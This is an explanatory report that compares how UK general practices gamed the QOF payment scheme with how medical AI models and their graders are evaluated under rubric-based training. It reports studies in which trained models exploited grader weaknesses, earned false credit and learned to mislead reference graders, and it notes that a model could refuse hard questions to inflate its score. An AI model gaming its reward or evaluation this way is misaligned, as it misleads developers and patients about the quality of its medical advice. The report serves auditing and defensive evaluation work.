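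The *InclusionMed* index averages the length-adjusted score, which allows partial credit, with results from tests such as PhysicianBench, where an AI agent completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints in 100 cases, so an agent that passed 90% of them would complete only about half the cases if its failures were spread at random. A score of 50 can therefore mean quite different things in two parts of the average.

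A buyer should ask for the failure rate on each critical item, the coverage score and the typical answer length, along with the same figures for the base model. For the feverish baby, the most useful figure is the percentage of answers with a clear instruction, near the start, for the parent to get urgent care now.

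## Deciding which cases may be left out of the score

General practices could leave patients out of a QOF indicator, and developers leave out questions and criteria when they train or test a model. Some exclusions protect patients or make the score fairer, but leaving out a case that would have failed also raises the score, even if neither the care nor the model's answers have improved.

### Nine reasons to leave a patient out

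*Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) reprints the QOF rules of March 2005, which gave nine reasons for exception reporting. Most were medical. The patient might be terminally ill or extremely frail, be allergic to the drug, have been unable to tolerate it, or have another illness that made treatment inappropriate, such as liver disease in someone due to take a cholesterol drug. A patient could also be on the highest dose they could tolerate and still miss the target. Other reasons applied when the patient had refused the test or treatment, or had not come for a review after at least three invitations in twelve months. A practice could also leave out people it had only just registered or diagnosed, and people who needed a service that wasn't available locally.

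The practice being paid also decided whether a reason for leaving out a patient applied. It could leave out any number of patients, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes outside inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness. But local NHS bodies monitored the share of patients each practice left out. According to *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, a practice with an unusually high or low rate had to have its data verified.

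Without a rule allowing some patients to be left out of the score, a doctor paid for blood pressure control would gain by overtreating patients who can't tolerate more drugs, or by avoiding them. This danger grows when payment depends on outcomes. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* (Boeckxstaens, De Smedt and colleagues, 2011) explains that exception reporting was meant to discourage doctors from selecting healthy, uncomplicated patients.

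Before the QOF, British practices received a fixed sum if they screened enough of the eligible women on their lists for cervical cancer or vaccinated enough of the children, with no exceptions allowed. As Gravelle's team points out, a practice could reduce the number of patients counted only by removing some from its list. Doctors recognised this incentive, but there were few documented cases of anyone acting on it, perhaps because the consequences for patients were so severe. Exception reporting made it easier to leave patients out of the count but did much less harm, since they stayed on the practice's list.

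Exceptions add to the allowance built into the QOF's upper payment thresholds. If full payment requires 70% and a practice excepts 12 of its 100 patients, it needs to treat only 62 of the other 88. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues studied 8,407 English practices in *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting* (2008). They concluded that once a practice has excepted its unsuitable patients, there is no reason to set the upper threshold below 100%. But Forbes and colleagues cite evidence that practices respond to higher thresholds by excepting more patients, which raises the score without much more of the intended care.

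### Two percentages for the same practice

Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and gets 80 of them below the limit. It excepts 12 of the other 20. The formula for its score is:

reported achievement = patients who met the target ÷ (patients with the condition − patients excepted)

The practice reports 80 ÷ 88, or 91%, although only 80% of its patients are below the limit. If full payment requires 90%, the twelfth exception qualifies the practice, because with eleven it would report 89.9%. Without exceptions, it would have to control ten more patients' blood pressure to qualify.

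Leaving out a patient whose blood pressure is above the limit can raise the score almost as much as bringing that patient's blood pressure under control. If 80 of 100 patients are below the limit, one more success raises the score to 81%, while one exception raises it to 80.8% (80 of 99). The gain from an exception is roughly the gain from a success multiplied by the current achievement rate, so at 90% an exception adds about nine tenths as much as a success. Recording an exception may take a minute, while controlling someone's blood pressure can take months.

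Gravelle and colleagues calculated both percentages for 65 indicators in Scottish practices in 2005–06. The table shows six of them.

| Indicator | Patients excepted | Reported achievement | Achievement among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure recorded (diabetes) | 1.8% | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Blood pressure below the limit (high blood pressure) | 5.7% | 79.2% | 74.7% |
| Blood sugar at or below the stricter target (diabetes) | 13.3% | 59.8% | 51.8% |
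| No seizures in the past year (epilepsy) | 21.6% | 71.2% | 55.8% |
| Influenza vaccination (asthma) | 26.6% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Treatment with a beta blocker (heart disease) | 27.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

The right percentage depends on the purpose. In *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England*, Ashworth, Medina and Morgan (2008) consider exceptions important for paying doctors fairly, since some failures are beyond a doctor's control. But they counted every patient in their own study, because doctors differ in how readily they exclude patients, which would have biased the comparison.

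Patients can also be left out of a score because they were never diagnosed. *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* (Kasteridis, Mason and colleagues, 2015) examined the annual review for people with dementia. English practices reported reviewing 75.6% of the patients on their dementia registers, or 81.9% once exceptions were excluded. The average register listed 29 people, but national estimates implied about 74 people with dementia per practice. The reviews therefore reached only about 30% of the people estimated to have dementia. Most of the others had no diagnosis, so practices did not have to give a reason for leaving them out.

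### How much of it was gaming

Most practices excepted few patients. A study of the QOF's first year by Doran and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for performance programs in the United Kingdom* (2009), found a median exception rate of 6%. A small number of practices appeared to have scored highly by excepting many patients. By 2008–09 the median was about 4.5%. Rates were lowest for indicators that only required a measurement, at a median of 2.7%, and highest for those that required a treatment, at 10%. Honest use would produce roughly this pattern, because more people have a good reason to avoid a drug than to avoid a blood pressure check.

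In the first-year study, the exception rate predicted reported achievement better than any other factor. An increase of 1% in exceptions was associated with an increase of 0.31% in achievement. The increase would have been about 0.8% for a practice at 80% if the extra exceptions had removed only patients who missed the target and care had otherwise been the same. Practices with more exceptions therefore probably treated a smaller share of all their patients. They may have had sicker patients, or they may have excluded patients they should have treated.

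Doran's team published another study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), it found that practices rarely excluded patients to hide missed targets and that payment schemes benefit from allowing exclusions.

Gravelle and colleagues looked for gaming by using the upper threshold, since only practices below it earn more from another exception. They compared exception rates in the second year between practices that had been above and below the threshold in the first, adjusting for patients' age, health and income. Practices that had started below it excepted 8.55% of patients, compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Only a quarter of the 56,980 combinations of practice and indicator started below the threshold, so the effect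 on all patients was much smaller. The paper's abstract gives a lower estimate of the difference for the same group, 0.87 percentage points.

The pattern appeared in 60 of the 65 indicators and was statistically significant in 36. It remained, though only about half as large, when the researchers compared indicators within the same practice, which rules out explanations such as a practice having unusually frail patients overall. The later published version, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2010), again concludes that the differences in exception rates suggest gaming.

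Some of these additional exceptions may have been legitimate. A practice just below the threshold has much more reason to search its records for patients who can't tolerate aspirin than one that already receives full payment. The test shows that payment influenced what practices recorded, but not whether the records were false. The same practices also gave a good deal of care they weren't paid for. Those above the threshold could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any money.

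A high exception rate is also weak evidence of gaming. The three indicators with the highest rates, for beta blockers, asthma vaccinations and seizures, were among the five that did not show the pattern. This test would miss a practice that got above the threshold in the first year by excepting many patients and kept doing so. But that is an unlikely explanation for beta blockers, because full payment required only 50%, and the average was already 54.7% with no patients excepted.

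Exceptions can also distort comparisons between groups of practices. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (2024) found that practices that had left the scheme scored lower on its indicators but also tended to except fewer patients. When the researchers included the excepted patients in the scores, the gap narrowed. They could not tell whether the exceptions were clinically justified.

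### Older, poorer and sicker patients

In *Are different groups of patients with stroke more likely to be excluded*, Simpson, Hannaford and colleagues (2007) had individual records for 32,401 Scottish patients who had had a stroke or mini-stroke, so they could see who was left out and why.

| Patients | Excepted as unsuitable | Excepted for refusing or not replying |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
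| Over 75 | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Without dementia | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| With dementia | 28.0% | 1.6% |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Practices were also more likely to exclude patients with several related illnesses from the blood pressure or cholesterol target. Simpson's team considers this appropriate, since older patients with dementia may be too frail for the target and people with several illnesses may not tolerate another drug. Practices with more stroke patients on their registers also excluded slightly more of them, perhaps because practices that are good at finding patients also find more for whom the targets are unsuitable.

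The second column of figures is more worrying because patients from the poorest areas were about twice as likely to be left out for refusing or not replying. Some made an informed choice, but others may have moved, had trouble reading the letter or been unable to take time off work. A practice meets the rule by sending three letters, even if they go to an old address and never reach the patient.

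*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports that patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses were slightly more likely to be left out of the score, and that patients left out were more likely to die in the following year. Boeckxstaens and colleagues found little variation by sex or social position. The higher death rate means that the reported score describes a healthier group than the practice looks after. It does not prove abuse, because terminal illness is a permitted reason for leaving a patient out. Forbes's team adds that the QOF gave practices no incentive to improve care for the patients with the most complex needs, since they were more likely to be left out.

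### Personalised care adjustments in England

In April 2019 England replaced exception reporting with personalised care adjustments. A practice can still remove a patient from the calculation, but it has to record which of five reasons applies: the care is unsuitable, the patient has chosen not to have it, the patient has not responded to invitations, the service is unavailable, or the patient is newly registered or newly diagnosed. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) sets out the current rules in a separate section. It took effect on 1 April 2026, and NHS England updated it in July. Scotland ended its payments under the framework in 2016.

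Exclusion rates still vary widely between indicators. In 2025–26, practices in England removed 28.5% of patients from the indicators for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, but 1.8% from those for smoking. The total doesn't show whether the lung patients were too ill for the care, didn't want it or never answered the letter. Recording the reasons separately makes it possible to find out, and each reason needs a different response from the practice. The practice still decides which patients to leave out.

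### Choosing which criteria apply

Rubric training also needs exemptions. If a rubric required every answer to follow the standard format of a clinical note, the model would learn to use that format even when replying to worried parents, much as treatment targets without exemptions can lead doctors to overtreat patients.

Health-SCORE, the list of 29 reusable criteria, has a documented way of avoiding this. Before a question is used in training, a language model rates each criterion's relevance to it on a five-point scale, and the system keeps only the criteria with higher ratings. An answer gains a point for each good feature it contains and loses a point for each fault, and the reward is the total divided by the number of criteria kept. The selection depends only on the question, so the model being trained can't exempt itself from a criterion by how it writes its answer. This is stricter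 than exception reporting, in which a practice could decide to exclude a patient after seeing the patient's results.

Yang and colleagues compared this selection with using all 29 criteria every time. On held-out health-data tasks, their eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 with selection and 0.051 without it. A model four times as large scored 0.416 with selection and 0.279 without it. Part of the difference comes from the criteria in the prompt. GPT-5, which the team did not train, scored 0.597 with the selected criteria in its prompt and 0.486 with all of them. Even so, applying every criterion to every case seems to work badly for models, and it would for patients too.

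The selector agreed with the physicians' own rubrics 83% of the time, and some of its mistakes will do more damage than others. For example, if a question about a rash doesn't mention medicines, the selector could reasonably leave out a criterion about unsafe doses. If the model then recommends a dose that is too high, the reward will not fall. This is an inference from how the method works, and Yang's team does not report such a case. A sensible precaution is to apply criteria for dangerous errors to every question, because those errors depend on the answer as well as the question.

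Leaving out a criterion can also raise the training curve without changing what the model learns. Suppose a question has ten criteria, and the answers meet six of them on average but all fail the same two. Dropping those two raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.75, but GRPO uses only the comparison between the answers, which stays the same. Dropping a criterion that only some answers meet is more serious, because training no longer rewards meeting it.

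### Dropping questions

Developers can leave whole questions out of training, testing or both. Leaving a question out of training means the model may not learn to handle it, while leaving it out of a test changes only the reported score. An exception in the QOF had both kinds of effect, because it removed the patient from the published figure and took away the practice's financial reason to treat them.

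A developer may drop a question because physicians disagree about it, as they did in more than a fifth of judgments on HealthBench's most carefully checked criteria. Training on a disputed criterion teaches the model the opinion of one side or of the grader. But disagreement is often limited to one criterion. If two doctors disagree about whether an answer should mention a follow-up appointment, the developer can drop that criterion and keep the question.

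Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 test questions. The developer then removes 200 questions as ambiguous, 40 of which the model had passed. The model has now passed 660 of 800, so its score rises from 70% to 82.5%. If ambiguity were unrelated to whether the model passed, about 140 of the removed questions would have been passes and the score would have stayed at about 70%. Instead, the developer removed 53% of the failures and only 6% of the passes.

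Here too, the developer may have had a good reason to remove the questions. Their criteria may be disputed, which would make them hard to pass and the lower score unfair. To find out, clinicians who don't know whether the model passed each question need to judge whether it is ambiguous. The developer should also remove the same questions from the base model's results. If the base model had passed 600 of the 1,000 questions, including 30 of the removed ones, its score would rise to 71%. The gain from training would then be about 11 points instead of 10, so the exclusion would have raised both models' scores but changed the comparison very little.

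Patients whose messages are dropped from the score may resemble those who never answered the practice's letters. People who are frightened, write in a second language or don't know which details matter tend to send short, unclear messages. A developer who intends no unfairness might easily discard "My baby has a fever" as too vague to mark, but a parent might write exactly that, and a good answer would ask the baby's age. This resemblance is an inference from the QOF evidence, but a developer can test it by comparing the dropped messages with the kept ones.

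Developers may also drop questions that are too hard to learn from. Under GRPO, a question already has no effect while all its answers fail, but a filter removes it permanently, even if the model would have succeeded with more attempts. If the model gives the urgent advice in 5% of its answers to emergency questions, a filter that discards a question after eight failures would remove about two thirds of these questions from training. With 32 attempts, it would still remove about a fifth. As with the veto, it is better to train on good examples first.

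RubricHub also leaves out data, but it drops weaker answers rather than difficult questions. Each of its example answers is the one with the highest rubric score out of six. The model therefore imitates the answers that rank best on the rubric, including any that score well because they are long.

### When the model declines or refers

A model can also create its own exemptions by refusing to answer or by telling the user to see a doctor. If the tester leaves these cases out, the model's responses determine which cases are scored, much as a medical practice might decide which of its patients count toward its score.

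Suppose the model learns to decline 170 of the same 1,000 questions, 150 that it would have answered wrongly and 20 that it would have answered correctly. It now gets 680 of the remaining 830 right, or 82%, but the share of all users who receive a correct answer has fallen from 70% to 68%. Users have still gained something, because wrong answers have fallen from 300 to 150. Neither the 82% nor the 68% shows this by itself. The clearest report gives all three results: 68% correct, 15% wrong and 17% declined.

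Whether a model should refer someone to a clinician instead of answering depends on the question. Referring a feverish two-month-old to urgent care is correct and should earn full credit. If a healthy adult asks how long a cold usually lasts, a referral is a failure, even though it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A rubric should therefore score a referral like any other advice, based on whether the person needed it, how soon they needed it, and whether the answer gave them anything useful to do in the meantime.

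Giving every refusal the same reward during training would be a mistake. If that reward were 0.5, the model would score higher by refusing any question on which it usually scores below 0.5, and those would tend to be the difficult ones. If it were zero, the model would learn to answer even when it lacked information it needed. Both predictions follow from how the reward works, and a developer could check them by counting refusals at several points in training.

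### A procedure for exemptions

The permitted reasons should be written down before anyone sees the results. "Ambiguous" is too loose because almost any failure can be made to fit it, whereas "Two of three clinicians, working separately, could not agree whether this criterion applies" is much harder to misuse. Each exemption should have one recorded reason, as in England's present scheme, so that a reviewer can separate disputed questions from those that lack information or fall outside the product's purpose.

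The people who decide which questions to leave out should not be on the team whose model is being tested, and they should not know which questions it passed. They also need to review every question, because if they review only the failures, ambiguous questions that the model happened to pass will stay in the test.

The developer should publish the score both with and without the exempted cases. Someone should mark the exempted cases where possible. Kontopantelis, Springate and Ashcroft (2016), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes*, did this for diabetes by counting how many exempted patients had met the targets. If the cases can't be marked, the developer can still give the lowest and highest possible scores. In the example above, counting all 200 exempted questions as failures gives 66%, and counting them all as passes gives 86%. With a range that wide, a buyer will want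 to know more about the exemptions before relying on the 82.5%.

The next step is to break the exemptions down by patient group. This invented breakdown uses the same 1,000 questions and 200 exclusions.

| Questions about | Total | Dropped | Pass rate, all questions | Pass rate, after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with one condition | 700 | 70 | 80% | 86% |
| People with several conditions | 300 | 130 | 47% | 71% |
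| **All** | **1,000** | **200** | **70%** | **82.5%** |

The overall rise of 12.5 points comes largely from dropping 43% of the questions about people with several conditions. For a hospital whose patients are mostly elderly, the 47% is the most useful figure in the table. Useful ways to group the questions for comparison include age, number of illnesses, the language of the message and how well it is written. Income is usually unknown for test questions, so differences like those in the Scottish stroke records may be harder to find.

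Finally, an independent clinician should review a random sample of the exemptions. If the clinician checks 60 and finds all of them justified, the true share of unjustified exemptions is probably below 5%. If several are unjustified, the developer should review every exemption. The clinician should sample most heavily from exemptions whose reasons depend most on judgment or became more common after a disappointing result. Gravelle's findings suggest that such a rise is a better warning sign than a high rate.

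Some exemptions also have to apply when the product is in use, because patients left out of a score may still need care. The patients a practice excepted from the dementia review, for example, could still end up in hospital. If a developer leaves children out of the test because the model is meant only for adults, parents may still ask the product about a sick child, and it should recognise these questions and direct the parent to suitable care.

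## Checking that credited items were really done

The QOF paid practices according to their computer records, and rubric training rewards a model according to the grader's verdicts. The records or verdicts can improve without any change in the care or the answers themselves. A model's answers are easier to check because they can be read in full, whereas past consultations can't be observed.

### Recorded care and delivered care

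Practices could raise their scores for blood pressure control just by measuring more patients, because a patient without a recorded reading counted as a failure. Ho and colleagues urge similar caution about care that practices did not routinely record before the payments, such as advice about pregnancy for women with epilepsy. If a doctor had always given this advice but only started ticking a box for it once it earned money, the records would show a large improvement even though the women were getting the same advice as before.

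Checking the records can't correct an indicator whose standard is too low. *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?* points out that general practitioners could meet the target for advising smokers to quit without giving any useful counselling. The record would still be accurate, just as a grader can correctly credit a response for meeting a criterion that is too weak.

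### Blood pressure readings at the payment limit

Ho's team cites a study of blood pressure readings that provides some of the best evidence of gaming in the records. Its researchers used the records of 107,148 people to estimate how family doctors responded when the QOF temporarily set a much stricter target for younger patients with high blood pressure.

| Response to the stricter target | Change in percentage points |
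|---|---|
| Prescribing blood pressure drugs | +1.2 |
| Measuring a patient more than once | +1.9 |
| Measuring again after a first reading above the new limit | +8.8 |
| Exempting the patient from the score | +0.8 |
| Recording a reading exactly at the new limit | +3.1 |

The target was meant to produce the extra prescribing, but the extra measuring is harder to judge. Blood pressure varies from minute to minute, so a doctor has good reason to repeat a high reading before adding a drug. But the QOF counts only the last reading in the preceding 12 months, so a second, lower reading replaces the first. NICE's *Quality statement 4* shows this rule for the indicator covering patients aged 80 and over.

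Suppose a patient's blood pressure is just above the limit, and any single reading has a 40% chance of falling within it. If the doctor measures again after each failed reading, the patient's chance of passing rises to 64% with a second reading and 78% with a third, even though every recorded number is genuine and the patient's health hasn't changed. Repeating the low readings as often as the high ones would remove the bias.

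The readings exactly at the limit are more suspicious. Under the stricter target, 16.6% of patients had one, compared with about 13.5% otherwise. Rounding to the nearest ten probably explains much of the 13.5%, but an unchanging habit of rounding can't explain why the share grew when the payment rule changed. Recording 142 as 140 would turn a failure into a success. The researchers concluded that doctors had both responded as intended and gamed the target. Ho's team adds that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year.

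The timing of payment affects care as well as records. UCLPartners, a London health partnership, reports that the share of patients in England with well-controlled blood pressure fell significantly after March 2023. The QOF measures performance on 31 March, and practices concentrate on recalling patients in the three or four months before that date. UCLPartners believes many thousands of people then went without the best treatment for at least six months. Some of the fall may have occurred only because patients' last readings had become too old to count.

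### How false credit grows during training

A grader gives false credit when it marks a criterion as met but the answer does not meet it. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had several graders mark the model's answers to 1,000 medical questions. They measured false credit by comparing these marks with the majority verdict of their three-model panel.

| Grader | Agreement with panel | False credit | Credit wrongly refused |
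|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (the strong grader) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (the weak grader) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, but it gave false credit about one and a half times as often, so GPT-OSS-20B may be the better choice for training. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that refusing credit for a good answer can slow learning, while crediting a bad one can teach the model to produce more like it. The paper did not measure either effect in training. It recommends reporting both kinds of error, because graders with similar overall accuracy can err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, finds that when rubric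 graders err, they mostly give credit where it isn't due.

Under GRPO, false credit does damage when the wording that earns it appears in some answers to a question but not others. Training makes that wording more common, so a grader that errs on 10% of criteria at the start can err much more often later.

To follow this process, Mahmoud's team tested the model on 300 questions every 25 training steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training grader marked as met at one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) but not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

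exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

In the medical run with the weak grader, the share of newly credited points that the panel judged unearned rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. In the science runs, the share rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and ranged from 19% to 28% with the strong one. When the team repeated the weakly graded medical run with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

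These percentages describe only new credit, so the 65% is not the false share of the model's total reward. Even if the model had learned nothing, some of the new credit would be false, because a grader makes mistakes on different criteria when the wording of an answer changes. The rise in the percentage is therefore more informative than its starting level.

The panel's marks show that the reward of the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The weak grader's own marks kept rising until about the end of training, so a developer who watched only those marks would have seen steady progress.

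Mahmoud's team calls its exploitation rates lower bounds because a criterion is left out of the count if even one panel model accepts it. This is true only if the panel is right when it unanimously rejects a criterion. Compared with about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, the panel's models scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally. The strong training grader scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Since the strong grader was about as good as the models checking it, some of the 15 to 21 points may be the panel's mistakes. The large gap between the two training runs is more convincing than the exact rate in either.

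HealthBench provides a further check, since neither run trained on its questions and another model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weakly graded run reached its highest score at step 200 and then lost part of its gain. Mahmoud's team reports losing a quarter of it, but the published scores work out to about a fifth. The strongly graded run kept nearly all of its gain, and its final improvement was about 60% larger than the weakly graded run's. A judge model without the rubric rated the weakly graded model 2.26 points below its base model on a seven-point scale, and the strongly graded model 0.95 points below. Better grading reduced this drop, and what remained probably reflects what the rubric left out.

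### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud's team collected 53,447 false credits from its four main runs. One language model described why each error happened, and a smaller one sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The criteria in the table are adapted from the paper, and the answers are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
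| Only part of a compound item is present | 36.0% | Explains that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | "Plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy." |
| The grader infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | Advises the user to see a doctor before taking any action | "Doctors often prescribe a steroid cream for this." |
| The answer makes a related but different claim | 29.4% | Warns that venous dermatitis, a skin condition caused by poor circulation, can lead to ulcers | "Venous dermatitis can leave brown patches on the skin." |

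All three answers are true and on topic, so a quick reader might credit them too. But the omissions can matter to a patient. Someone who reads that doctors often prescribe a steroid cream may use an old tube from the bathroom cabinet, and someone who expects only brown patches may ignore an open sore.

In the largest subgroup, about a third of all cases, the criterion requires two things and the answer contains only one. The grading instructions required every grader to refuse credit unless all parts were present, but this evidently wasn't enough. The instructions also made an exception for examples introduced by "such as" or "including", where one example could earn full credit. An answer may therefore meet the criterion "warning signs, including a stiff neck and a rash" by mentioning only one of the two.

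The weak grader gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of false credit were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a grader's weaknesses from an early sample, before the errors become common.

### Planted biases

Real graders have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting one known bias at a time. One copy of a grader scored each answer against the rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The team trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and recorded the two parts separately.

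The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the combined score had clearly diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The table gives the results for training on HealthBench.

| Training reward | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation began at step | HealthBench score after training |
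|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | – | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Bonus for certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | – | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers early in training. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more typical of poor answers. Blessings were about equally common in good and poor answers, so training for better answers didn't discourage them, and the model learned to earn the bonus for blessings first. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, so training on the ordinary score discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

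How quickly a bias spreads after the model finds it depends more on how easy the feature is to write. When asked to, Qwen3-4B produced the required words every time, self-praise 95% of the time, and the fixed layout 66% of the time. In separate runs on instruction following, the layout spread much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected its speed. On HealthBench the model never exploited the layout, perhaps because it almost never produced it by chance.

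Self-praise took longest to appear, yet it left the model 6.7 points below its untrained score. A short trial run that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will be safe.

The link between odds ratio and timing comes from only six runs in which exploitation occurred, all with one small model. A bonus for a single planted feature is also simpler than the mixture of biases in a real grader. Still, the results suggest looking first at features that good medical answers often have, such as a sympathetic opening or an orderly list of causes. A developer can add such a feature to an answer that fails a criterion and see whether the grader's verdict changes.

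### What physicians' verdicts can validate

Physicians' marks are the obvious standard for checking a grader, but physicians disagree with one another in 22.5% of HealthBench cases, which limits the agreement any grader can reach. Suppose two physicians mark every item and a grader matches them whenever they agree. In the other 22.5% of cases it can match only one of them, so its agreement with a physician picked at random is 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or about 89%. A developer who reports 95% agreement with individual physicians has probably used easier cases.

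Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts of "met" or "not met", and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the combination of conversation, answer and criterion. That share includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement about them. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians are not the main source of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

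Rewriting the criteria may not help much either, because differences between criteria explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were also about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the baby's age to a test question may settle some disputes, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

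A developer can compare the grader's verdicts with those of individual physicians, with unanimous verdicts, or with verdicts physicians reached through discussion. Individual verdicts contain the disagreement just described. Unanimous cases avoid it but leave out borderline answers, where lenient grading can most increase a model's reward during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 18 graders had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

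Resolving graders' disagreements takes more work, but the resulting verdicts include the difficult cases. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues produced a set of such verdicts for *JHealthBench-L* in November 2026, while adapting HealthBench consultations to Japanese health care. Two physicians separately marked a commercial model's answers, and a physician-led group then resolved their disagreements. The set contains 997 verdicts from 77 consultations.

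The two physicians' initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their balanced F1, another measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.756. Nine grader set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts, which shows that graders can follow a considered medical judgment fairly well. It doesn't prove that they were better than the physicians, because the physicians were compared with each other, while the graders were compared with verdicts from which much of the disagreement had already been removed.

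Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model run with its reasoning mode off, got the best result. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much more capable model in general, came last. General ability is therefore a poor guide to choosing a grader, and developers need to test graders on the task itself.

The Japanese team also found that 7.3% of verdicts changed when the same grader marked the same answers against the same criteria again. Regrading only the failures would therefore inflate the score, because some failures could become passes but no passes could become failures.

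Some criteria were wrong. More than a third of the problems the team corrected came from the original HealthBench, including one criterion that took away 8 points for desirable first aid. Another criterion, translated from a consultation in Brazil about chest pain, required the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers to the Japanese version met it, so even a perfectly accurate grader would have refused them all credit. After the physicians replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's, 48 of the answers met the criterion.

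All these validation figures come from answers by models that had not been trained against the grader being tested. A grader may do well on ordinary answers but badly on those of a model that has learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses over hundreds of training steps. Validation before training helps the developer choose a grader, but the developer also needs to check it during training.

### Auditing a training run

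Ho and colleagues recommend evaluating payment schemes with independent measurements rather than the data that practices report to get paid. In rubric training, this means auditing the model without using the grader that trained it.

The first step is to split compound criteria. "Tells the parent to get urgent care now and not to wait for the fever to fall" should become two questions for the grader. If one half is useless without the other, the program can still require both before it awards the points. The grader then no longer has to check that both halves were met, which is where it most often fails. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes roughly half of its improvement in grader agreement to specific criteria that don't overlap, though it calls this evidence anecdotal and does not cover medicine.

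Clinicians need to test the revised criteria, because clearer wording can make models agree on the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had models clarify rubrics, including HealthBench's, without human grades. The model graders then agreed with one another more often, but no more often with people.

The auditing panel should have at least three models, none from the developer of the training grader or of the model being trained. Related models may make the same mistakes, as in the September 2026 study of weighted sums. Each panel model should also be tested against settled physician verdicts. The panel should stay the same throughout the run, since changing a grader can change the score more than training does. In *Rubricon* (2026), three graders gave the same saved answers to HealthBench questions scores of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.57.

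A strong panel of grader models can also be misled. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained with graders that reason before they mark. These models learned to write answers that also misled the separate reference grader, and they reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test. Human reviewers are needed to detect errors that all the models share.

Clinicians should mark a random sample of the newly credited criteria, including some that the panel accepted, without knowing the grader's verdict, the panel's verdict or which checkpoint produced the answer. Two clinicians should mark each item separately, and a third should settle any disagreements. The sample should also include criteria that the grader did not credit, to measure how often it wrongly withholds credit.

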